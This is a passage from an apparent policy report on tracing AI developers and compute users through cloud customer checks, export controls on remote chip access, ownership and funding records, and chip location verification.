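In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The identity checks originated in an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after operators linked to Russia broke into government networks in the SolarWinds hack. Hackers were renting American servers and leaving before anyone could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added requirements covering the training of large AI models. The proposed rule was much broader than Egan and Heim's plan because it applied to foreign customers of any size, including those on free trials.

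California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was closer to their plan. It applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster, and required checks when a customer, American or foreign, used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

| | Commerce Department's proposal | SB 1047 |
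|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, email, telephone; for companies, the jurisdiction of incorporation | Identity, email, telephone, business purpose |
| Beneficial owners | Names, with the same checks as the customer | Not listed |
| Payment | Means and source, such as card, account, transaction or cryptocurrency wallet numbers | Means and source, with similar examples |
| Use | Places of use; internet addresses, with the date and time of each access | Internet addresses, with the date and time of each access |
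| Retention | At least two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |

The payment line would have linked compute to money. A customer can invent a company name, but a payment has to clear, and a card or account number leads to a bank that has made its own checks. A cryptocurrency wallet is a weaker lead, because its holder may never have shown anyone an identity document.

Some customers pay with credits instead of cash, and the Commerce proposal covered one such case. In its example, an American company invests in a foreign one, and part of the investment consists of credits for using the American company's own machines. The American company would have to report the transaction if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train a large model. Its records would then show that it was both the foreign company's cloud provider and its investor.

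Providers had a separate duty to report large training runs by foreign customers within 15 days. Each report had to include the customer's ultimate beneficial owner and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. The department was to define later which models counted. A provider that deliberately avoided learning the facts was still treated as having "knowledge" of them. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the maximum for a $140 million rental would be $280 million.

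The fields listed for these reports did not include the model's name or the data centre's location. The department would have known that a certain foreign company had carried out a training run of a certain size on certain dates. That narrows the search for a model's developer considerably, especially since there are so few runs of that size, but matching the run to a particular model would still require other evidence.

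SB 1047 had a different weakness in its definition of a computing cluster, which required the same capacity as Executive Order 14110, or about 101,000 H100s. But 38,000 H100s are enough to train a covered model in 90 days, so an operator with 40,000 could have rented out all of them for such a run without having to check the customer.

Neither SB 1047 nor the Commerce Department's proposed rule became law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, imposes no comparable duty on cluster operators. The Commerce Department took comments on its rule until 29 April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had been the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order on identity checks remained in place, but the department appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026. The payment details that providers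 keep are therefore mostly those they need for billing.

### What banks' experience suggests

Supporters of these checks usually cite the rules for banks, which have worked less well than the comparison implies. Those rules require banks to identify their customers, look more closely at risky ones and report suspicious activity.

Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, as Egan and Heim recount, and few American banks complied. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. More recently, shell companies have made it hard for the authorities to see who is behind an account.

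This history provides some evidence about compliance but very little about crime, since more reports don't necessarily mean less money laundering. Egan and Heim don't estimate how much laundering the checks prevent, but they cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The American agency that receives the reports had a budget of $229 million for 2024.

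How much of that burden would carry over to cloud providers depends on which customers they check. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, a provider might investigate a few dozen customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars. If a thorough check cost $100,000 (an invented figure, probably too high), it would add 0.2% to a $50 million order. The Commerce proposal would have applied even to foreigners renting a small server for a few dollars a month. A $5 check could cost more than the provider earns from such a customer, so providers would be much closer to the position of banks and would probably face similar costs.

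Structuring, or splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, should also be harder with compute than with cash. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten small clusters in different places are a poor substitute for a large one because the chips have to exchange data quickly during training. Moving a partly trained model from one cloud provider to another avoids this problem, and providers would have to share information to detect it. American competition law may restrict such sharing. Egan and Heim hope for official guidance permitting it, and mention cryptographic methods that let two companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

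Banks' checks on customers are coordinated internationally, while cloud companies' checks are not. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets common standards for banks, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through a network called the Egmont Group. If a launderer moves money abroad, someone in the receiving country often has similar records. Heim and colleagues suggest a comparable body for compute but expect it to be harder to create, since a country that doubts the risks of AI could attract business by requiring fewer checks.

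### Privacy, trade secrets and dependence on American companies

The broad scope of the Commerce proposal drew most of the criticism. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the rule had "fatal flaws" and would harm internet users who value the security of their personal and commercial information. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a think tank that generally favours technological innovation, accepted the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the proposed measures would not work. Some respondents had already told the department in 2021 that capable hackers would get around identity checks. If they are right, the checks would reduce honest customers' privacy without identifying the hackers they were meant for.

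A high threshold answers most of the objection. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to companies working at the frontier of AI, and they point out that European data protection law is much stricter about information on people than information on companies. But a company's file under Egan and Heim's plan would still contain personal information, namely its directors' names and its owners' home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers. Collecting less is possible. The Commerce Department left national identity numbers out of its own list because it judged them burdensome and unnecessary, and SB 1047 let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's.

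Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers hold the detailed records themselves and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, or when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The Commerce proposal required providers to protect the records from outsiders and from employees with no need to see them. These restrictions would also make it harder for a person harmed by an AI system to learn who the customer was, because a court or regulator would have to act first.

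Reporting also raises a trade secret problem, because the dates and size of a training run can show a competitor how far along a developer is. The cloud provider is sometimes a competitor itself. Google, for example, rents machines to companies whose models compete with its own. Providers have the billing data with or without a reporting duty, but such a duty would give it to the government too. The Commerce proposal also asked for information that billing records don't contain, including the customer's cybersecurity practices and any thefts of its models in the previous four years. Allison and Triolo (2024) observe in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that providers would probably have to rely on customers to report such matters. If so, the provider's records on those points would be only as reliable as the customers' own statements.

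Foreign governments had a broader complaint. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo, and the rule would have let the US government order them to cut off a foreign customer. French AI experts warned President Macron that the rule endangered privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The CLOUD Act of 2018, which made it easier for American authorities to obtain data held on servers abroad, had already provoked a backlash in France, and the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States.

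Allison and Triolo replied that the training reports would at first affect only a few foreign companies, most of which had already promised to share information about their models. They also described an alternative in which developers report to their own governments, and the governments exchange selected information under agreed rules. American cloud companies would then only confirm that a customer had notified someone. Heim and colleagues suggest something similar for allied countries. This arrangement would meet the objection about sovereignty better than a promise of restraint from the US government. It would also add a step to any trace that crosses a border. For example, an investigator in Brazil asking about a French company's run on American machines would depend on the French government for the information.

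### Customers and workloads missing from the files

When a company runs AI workloads on its own machines, no outside provider keeps records of that use. Some of the largest owners of AI compute, such as Google and Meta, train their own models on it. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its own use "internal". However, a company's records of its own use are a weaker check than an independent provider's records, because when the provider and the developer are the same company, or close partners, both gain from a false report. For such cases, Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

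Resellers create another gap because they rent machines in bulk and let them out again, so the cloud company's records may list only the reseller. To address this, the Commerce proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had to drop it within 30 days. However, the proposal did not count an American cloud company's foreign subsidiary as an American provider, so a customer who signed with one might have avoided the checks while renting the same kind of machine.

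Many people who use AI pay for access to a model that someone else runs, rather than renting machines themselves. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, and the Commerce proposal covered only services on which customers can run software they choose. If someone uses a hosted chatbot to plan a fraud, the cloud company's customer is the chatbot's operator, and perhaps only the operator knows who the user was.

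The most serious omission results from the threshold. Suppose the intruder who broke into a hospital's network had downloaded a free model and rented eight H100s for a week to run it. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $2,700. Even at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform only about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of SB 1047's threshold of $10^{26}$. Neither SB 1047 nor Egan and Heim's plan would have required the provider to check this customer. The Commerce proposal would have required a check if the intruder was foreign, but it exempted customers from verification once the provider had established that they were American.

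The threshold that makes these schemes acceptable also means that providers need not keep the records that would identify most people who misuse a model. A short list of thoroughly checked customers could be enough to find the company that trained a very large model. But an investigator looking for the hospital's intruder would have only an email address, a card number and an access log, any of which might belong to someone whose account the intruder had stolen.

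The Commerce proposal would also have let a provider delete a customer's details two years after the account closed. If a developer finished training a model in early 2026 and closed its account that March, the provider could delete those details in March 2028, while copies of the model could remain in use for years. SB 1047 would have required records to be kept for seven years, which is closer to how long a model may stay in use. The European Union requires developers to keep their own documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market.

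## Ownership and funding records

A cloud provider's customer file can be accurate and still identify only a company with no staff. Suppose a small company registered in Singapore rents 2,000 AI chips. Its only shareholder is a nominee, a firm that holds shares for a client and votes as the client instructs. The client is a Hong Kong holding company owned by an AI developer in Hangzhou. The Singapore company gives the provider its real name and pays its bills, but nobody there decides what to train.

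The parties behind an account holder differ in what they can make it do.

| Party | What it can control | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner: holds the shares in its own name | Votes and sales, though a nominee must follow its client's instructions | Company registers |
| Beneficial owner: the person who in the end owns or controls the company | The nominee's vote, and through it the company | Beneficial-ownership registers, banks' files |
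| Ultimate parent: the company at the top of the chain | The boards of the companies below it | Group accounts, export-licence applications |
| Investor: puts in money for a share | A vote in proportion to its shares, sometimes a board seat or a veto, sometimes nothing | Investment contracts, securities filings |
| Lender | Conditions in the loan contract, and the collateral if the borrower defaults | Loan contracts, public notices of collateral |
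| Grant-giver | The purpose of the money, and whether to pay the next instalment | Award databases, charities' tax returns |

A beneficial owner is a person and an ultimate parent is a company, so a search for one may not find the other. Microsoft is the ultimate parent of its subsidiaries, but no single person owns enough of Microsoft to count as its beneficial owner under the usual 25% test. The Singapore company's ultimate parent is the developer in Hangzhou. Its beneficial owner may be the developer's founder, if he still holds most of the shares.

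### Renting chips to a company with a Chinese parent

American export controls on AI chips depend mainly on the buyer's parent company. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the buyer itself is located, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

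The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Singapore company would have needed a licence to buy its 2,000 chips, but could rent them without one. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company under American restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the cloud as the easiest way around the limits on physical chips.

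In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access itself (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bureau then used its existing powers to issue a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule attaches the licence to the chips a data centre uses, not to the rental contract.

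The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are for use in a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. The rule depends on where the customer or its parent is based, so it covers data centres anywhere in the world, including Norway, although Johnson places the affected data centres in the embargoed countries themselves.

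Data centres and chip exporters must also investigate their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This check covers more owners than the licence test does. If a Chinese fund holds 15% of a Dutch start-up, the start-up doesn't have a Chinese ultimate parent, but its supplier should still find out about the fund. An investigator could therefore learn of minority owners from a supplier's file, even if the supplier needed no licence.

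The duty continues after the sale. If the Norwegian data centre buys chips for local customers and two years later begins serving a company with a Chinese parent above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an operator who had no part in the original export. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. If a Chinese group bought the data centre's largest tenant, the same chips would presumably then be serving a company with a Chinese parent, and an operator that checked ownership only when the account was opened would miss the change.

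Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau issued the rule without prior public comment and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopping site or social network shows its users, are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a security threat. This exemption may be the hardest part for the data centre operator to apply. A customer could train a recommender system for six months and a language model for the next six on the same chips, and the bills would look alike. The operator would have to rely on the customer's declaration, supported by measurements of power and network traffic that may not show which kind of system was trained.

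The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Together with the licence applications, these reports should show the government who is receiving advanced chips in the five countries, whoever the buyer's parent is. An American cloud company's purchases in Malaysia would appear in a government file within weeks, but the customers renting its chips might not.

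The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a classification that would have placed some trained models under export control. The government will therefore have records of who received the chips, but not of exports of the models trained on them.

### A capacity threshold and a training threshold

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For a group of chips, the licensing instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026 added up the TPP of each one. At the H100's 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the threshold is equivalent to

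$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}$$

At $2 per chip-hour, renting that many would cost about $13 million a year. Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for computing clusters was about 133 times higher. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which are a little more than twice as fast, are enough.

To reach the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need

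$$\frac{10^{25}}{760 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.40} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 385 days. A limit on capacity and a limit on training compute therefore catch different customers. The Singapore company's 2,000 chips are well over the capacity limit from the first day. If it rents them for only a month, it can train a model with about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. A company that rents the same chips for a year to run a finished model is also over the capacity limit, though it has trained nothing. In contrast, a company with 700 chips stays below the limit, but can reach $10^{25}$ FLOP if it is willing to wait 14 months.

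The capacity limit is easier to apply, because the supplier knows how many chips a customer has ordered before the work begins. However, customers can stay under the limit by using fewer chips for longer. That may be acceptable for security, since a model that takes 14 months to train will probably be out of date by the time it is finished, but it is less acceptable for tracing, because someone can still do harm with an outdated model.

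The obvious way to avoid a capacity limit is to rent 700 chips at each of five sites, but the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Training one large model across the five sites would require close links between them, which would probably bring the sites within the definition. A customer could train five separate small models without those links. The 3,500 chips could together perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in 84 days, but no single model would use more than a fifth of that.

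### Security reasons and commercial objections

The government argues that a Chinese company can do the same things with a rented chip as with one it owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. The bureau argues in the rule that this much computing power can train or run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The argument about consistency is strong, because it made little sense to require a licence for selling a Chinese subsidiary one chip while letting it rent thousands.

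It is less certain that the checks will work, because they depend on the supplier finding the real parent. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that American officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A company can also move its headquarters. If the Hangzhou developer's founders set up a new parent in Singapore and transferred the business to it, the ultimate parent would change, though the same people might be training the same models. The duty to investigate indirect control is meant for such cases, but a supplier has far weaker powers of investigation than a government.

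Much of the industry's objection concerns scope. Morrison Foerster expects companies to contest the threshold and how it adds sites together, and advises operators to consider keeping the machines that serve customers with a parent of concern separate from the rest. The firm also calls some of the bureau's statements about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". If an operator relied on the 2009 opinion, the government may now regard its older contracts as violations.

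The cost of checking ownership depends partly on whether the limit applies to small customers' combined capacity. If each customer is counted separately, a data centre can concentrate on those who spend at least $13 million a year, for whom a $100,000 investigation adds less than 1% to the bill. If their capacity is combined, the operator has to know who owns every customer renting eight chips, because a hundred such customers with Chinese parent companies would together exceed the limit. The checks would then cost more relative to what each customer pays, which was also the difficulty with the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers.

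Southeast Asia faces risks beyond compliance costs. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts there expect closer scrutiny to slow growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also raises a concern about reputation. In response, Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws, Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

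American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* warned that earlier bills on remote access would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad. That objection is weaker against the November rule, which does not apply to American customers of foreign data centres unless they have a parent of concern.

### What a 50% test includes and misses

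Finding the ultimate parent is simple when each company in a chain owns all of the next. When a company has several part-owners, a rule has to set how much ownership counts. The bureau adopted such a rule in September 2025 for its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Under this "affiliates rule", a company would face the same restrictions as a listed company if one or more listed companies owned at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly.

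The bureau suspended the rule that November, after a trade truce with China. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The way it counts indirect ownership is still worth working through, because the Treasury Department uses the same method for financial sanctions. Take a listed company with holdings in two cloud providers:

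```
Listed company
├── owns 60% of Holding 1 ── which owns 50% of Cloud 1
└── owns 49% of Holding 2 ── which owns 100% of Cloud 2
```

The restrictions pass down the ownership chain one link at a time, and each link requires stakes totaling at least 50%. The listed company owns 60% of Holding 1, which owns 50% of Cloud 1, so both are covered, even though the listed company's economic share in Cloud 1 is only 30% (0.6 × 0.5). Its economic share in Cloud 2 is 49%, but Cloud 2 is not covered because the listed company owns only 49% of Holding 2. If a second listed company bought 1% of Holding 2, the two companies' stakes would add up to 50%, and both Holding 2 and Cloud 2 would be covered.

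An owner who wants to avoid the rule will therefore aim for 49%. The bureau expected this and told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but not the size of its stake had to find out or apply for a licence. Finding out requires a reliable shareholder list for every company in the ownership chain, often from several countries.

While the affiliates rule is suspended, a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China still needs a licence for advanced AI chips under the 2023 test, regardless of which companies are on the Entity List. The rule would have mattered more for other goods, and for affiliates of listed companies outside the embargoed countries.

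### Investors who have to ask about training compute

Export rules make suppliers find out who owns their customers. Under the US outbound investment rules, which the Treasury Department has run since 2 January 2025, investors must find out what a company has trained. These rules restrict American investment in companies from mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on certain technologies, including AI. A company registered elsewhere can also count if Chinese owners hold at least 50% of it.

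The investor's duty depends on the training compute of the company's AI systems:

- above $10^{23}$ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal;
- above $10^{25}$ operations, the investment is illegal;
- for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it is illegal above $10^{24}$.

Some uses of AI trigger the duties whatever the size of the model. For example, an American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI for military purposes or mass surveillance.

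Leaving aside any question about use, DeepSeek's published compute figures for V3 and for V4-Pro's pre-training both fall in the range that requires notice, below the threshold for a ban. An investor could not safely rely on these figures alone, since V4-Pro's later training might have taken its total past that threshold. The rules call for a reasonable and diligent inquiry, which in practice means asking the company for its figures and getting a contractual assurance that they are right.

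The notice to the Treasury identifies the investor and the Chinese company and describes the activity that made the deal reportable. Of the ownership and funding records discussed here, it comes closest to connecting an investor's money with the total compute used in training. Investors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. The Treasury generally keeps the notices confidential, so they are useful to its own investigators but not to an injured person's lawyer.

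Shares traded on a stock exchange are generally exempt from the duty, as are ordinary loans that don't give the lender rights like those of a shareholder. The duty applies when an investment is made, and the company's later growth doesn't trigger it again. An American fund that bought into a start-up when its largest model had used $10^{22}$ operations doesn't have to sell when the next model uses $10^{26}$, although putting in more money would be a new transaction.

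Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, shows another gap. Semafor reported in May 2025 that the Treasury was asking about an investment in the company by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply, partly because Manus built its product on other companies' models instead of training its own. An investor in a company that hasn't trained a model has no training total to check, even though the company's agent may be as capable as one from a company that spent $100 million on training.

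Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which also extends it to more technologies and to other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the regulations. The 2025 thresholds apply until the new regulations replace them.

### Who can read an ownership register

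Many countries have created registers of beneficial owners because criminals were using shell companies to hide money. These registers could help identify who is behind an account, but they differ widely in whom they cover and who may search them.

| Register | Who should appear | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | People with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the power to appoint most of the board, or other significant control | Anyone, free of charge |
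| European Union's national registers | Generally people with more than 25%, or control by other means | Authorities, banks and others with checking duties, and people who can show a legitimate interest |
| Singapore | People and companies with significant ownership or control | Authorities |
| United States | Since March 2025, only the foreign owners of foreign companies registered to do business there | Authorities and, with the company's consent, banks |

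When the American register opened in January 2024, it would have covered most small companies, including a Delaware shell company that someone might use to rent a cluster. Large operating companies were exempt from the start, so the register was never going to help much with a developer the size of OpenAI. In March 2025, the Treasury also exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the register no longer helps trace the owners of American shell companies either.

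Access to company ownership registers narrowed in Europe after the European Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening them to the general public violated owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Journalists and campaigners who investigate money laundering can still obtain access by showing a legitimate interest. It is less clear that someone harmed by an AI system could do so, because the European rules define that interest largely in terms of financial crime.

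Even Britain's open register has had a problem with accuracy. For most of its existence, companies could enter names without anyone checking them. Compulsory identity verification began only in November 2025, with existing companies given time to comply. The 25% threshold also leaves a gap. If five investors each own 20% of a company and none controls it in another way, the register may correctly show no one with significant control.

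### What securities filings and loans reveal

Companies that sell shares to the public disclose far more. Before its first public sale in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, which anyone can read online, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must identify shareholders with more than 5% of the votes, describe dealings with directors and large shareholders, and attach important contracts, although the company may black out some commercial terms. These filings are stronger evidence than a blog post about the same facts because false statements in them can lead to legal liability.

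Anthropic's filing of October 2026 shows why a list of shareholders is not enough to establish who controls a company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes two unusual arrangements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, though its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, leaving the public shareholders who fund the company with almost no control.

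The affiliates rule counts percentages of ownership, so someone applying its method could miss both the trust and the founders' share. The British definition would do better because it includes the power to appoint most of the board. The term "beneficial owner" adds to the confusion because American securities rules apply it to anyone with the power to vote or sell a share. A fund manager can therefore appear as the beneficial owner of shares that its clients paid for.

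Before the filing, outsiders had learned about Anthropic's investors piece by piece. The New York Times reported in March 2025, from court documents, that Google owned 14% of the company but had no voting rights and no board seat. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor, put in $500 million in 2022. According to evidence at the trial of FTX's founder, this was customers' money. The share records correctly identified the buyer but could not show whose money it was, which emerged only through a bankruptcy and a criminal prosecution.

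Filings by companies that rent out computing hardware can reveal what AI developers leave out. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, went public in March 2025, and its registration statement disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. An investigator looking for the machines behind one of Microsoft's services would therefore have good reason to ask CoreWeave. The filing doesn't show which model ran on which cluster, because securities rules cover large commitments and risks to shareholders, not FLOP totals.

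Companies now also use chips as collateral. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia H100s from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone. A lender may have to seize and sell the chips, so it will probably want to know how many there are and where they are, as well as which customer's rent will repay the loan. If so, the loan file would connect the hardware to an owner, a tenant and a source of money, which few other records do.

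The loan file is private, but an American lender normally files a short notice with a state government to protect its claim against other creditors. The notice, which anyone can search for, names the borrower and the lender and describes the collateral. However, the description may be as vague as "all assets", and the borrower is often a subsidiary that exists only to own the chips. In Britain, lenders generally register a copy of the document that creates the claim, which gives more detail than the American notice.

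Grants are easier to find when the money comes from a government or a foundation. The United States publishes its federal awards in a searchable database, and American private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns. But the names of a public charity's donors are generally confidential. If a donor gives $10 million to a charity and the charity gives it to an AI laboratory, the public can learn that the charity funded the laboratory but usually not who gave the charity the money.

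### Funders in proposals to govern compute

Most compute-governance proposals use information about funding to assess someone other than the funder. Egan and Heim's questions about the origin of capital and the payment details in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal were both ways to assess a cloud customer. The department's reporting duty for investments made in cloud credits applied to the investor only because the investor was also the cloud provider. A venture capital firm that gave a developer cash to rent the same machines would not have had to report the investment.

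The laws on large models have the same gap. The European documentation form, for example, has no field for who paid for training. The ownership statements required by New York's RAISE Act should reveal some investors, but they would omit a lender that financed all of a developer's chips in return for interest, because that lender would not be an owner.

Leaving funders out is practical because a company building a leading model may have hundreds of investors, most of whom know less about its training runs than its cloud provider does. If each investor had to report, the reports would mostly repeat what the developer had told them. The outbound investment rules avoid some of this duplication by applying only to certain countries and technologies, and by exempting small holdings in some funds.

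A narrower reporting duty could cover only the few funders who have information independent of the developer's. A lender with a claim on 20,000 chips has its own reasons to count them, and an investor who pays in cloud credits can see how fast the developer uses them. Their figures could be checked against the developer's declared chip-hours without requiring a report from every shareholder. This duty would leave open whether those funders should also be legally or morally responsible for what the developer does with the chips.

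## Records made by the chips themselves

A lender with a claim on 20,000 chips could visit the data centre to count them, but some of the evidence can also come from the chips themselves. Each chip has its own serial number, and the time it takes to return a signal puts an upper limit on its distance from the sender. Newer chips can sign statements about their own software, and researchers have proposed chips that would keep traces of every model they train.

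### A list of serial numbers and owners

The simplest device record is a registry that lists the owner of each chip by serial number. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one as part of a plan for checking that nobody secretly trains a large model in breach of agreed rules. Tracking would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen worldwide could make the kind of chips used for efficient AI training. Governments would count the factories' output and follow the chips through cutting, packaging and sale. If a batch went missing, whoever last held it would be responsible. The final owner would report any resale or loss.

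Data-centre operators buy most of these chips and already keep stock lists, so the paperwork would be modest. The weak point is resale, because an owner who quietly sells 200 chips has no reason to update the registry, so the sale would not show up there. Shavit proposes that inspectors ask to see randomly chosen chips and read their serial numbers.

### Measuring distance by delay

A remote check of a chip's location relies on the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key stored inside. The time between sending and receiving sets an upper limit on the distance. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds,

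$$\text{distance} \le \frac{300{,}000 \times 0.010}{2} = 1{,}500\ \text{km}$$

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. An investigator who can't be sure the signal went by fibre all the way has to use the larger limit, which is based on the speed in a vacuum.

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hong Kong. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so the round trip would take 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove much less, because a chip in Guangzhou, only about 800 km away, could also reply in that time. The checker would need a faster reply, or several servers in different places. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

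Congestion and detours lengthen the delay, but nothing can shorten it below the physical minimum. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may come from a smuggled chip or from a correctly located one with a bad connection. The method locates whatever device holds the key, so it depends on the key staying inside the chip. It also narrows the location only to a region. A circle with a 1,000 km radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, which may be precise enough for export control but not for finding a particular building.

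### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a monitoring tool that does this, now called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. The customer can then see the health, energy use and physical location of its chips, according to TechSpot. The system uses the servers' measurements and the delay in their communications to check whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

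The tool was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They will use the tool to confirm the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

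According to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, the display shows machines that the customer has enrolled. A smuggler would not enroll any. But Nvidia or its distributors know what they sold, and somebody can compare their sales records with the list of enrolled machines. If a provider bought 2,000 chips and only 1,700 appear, they can ask about the other 300.

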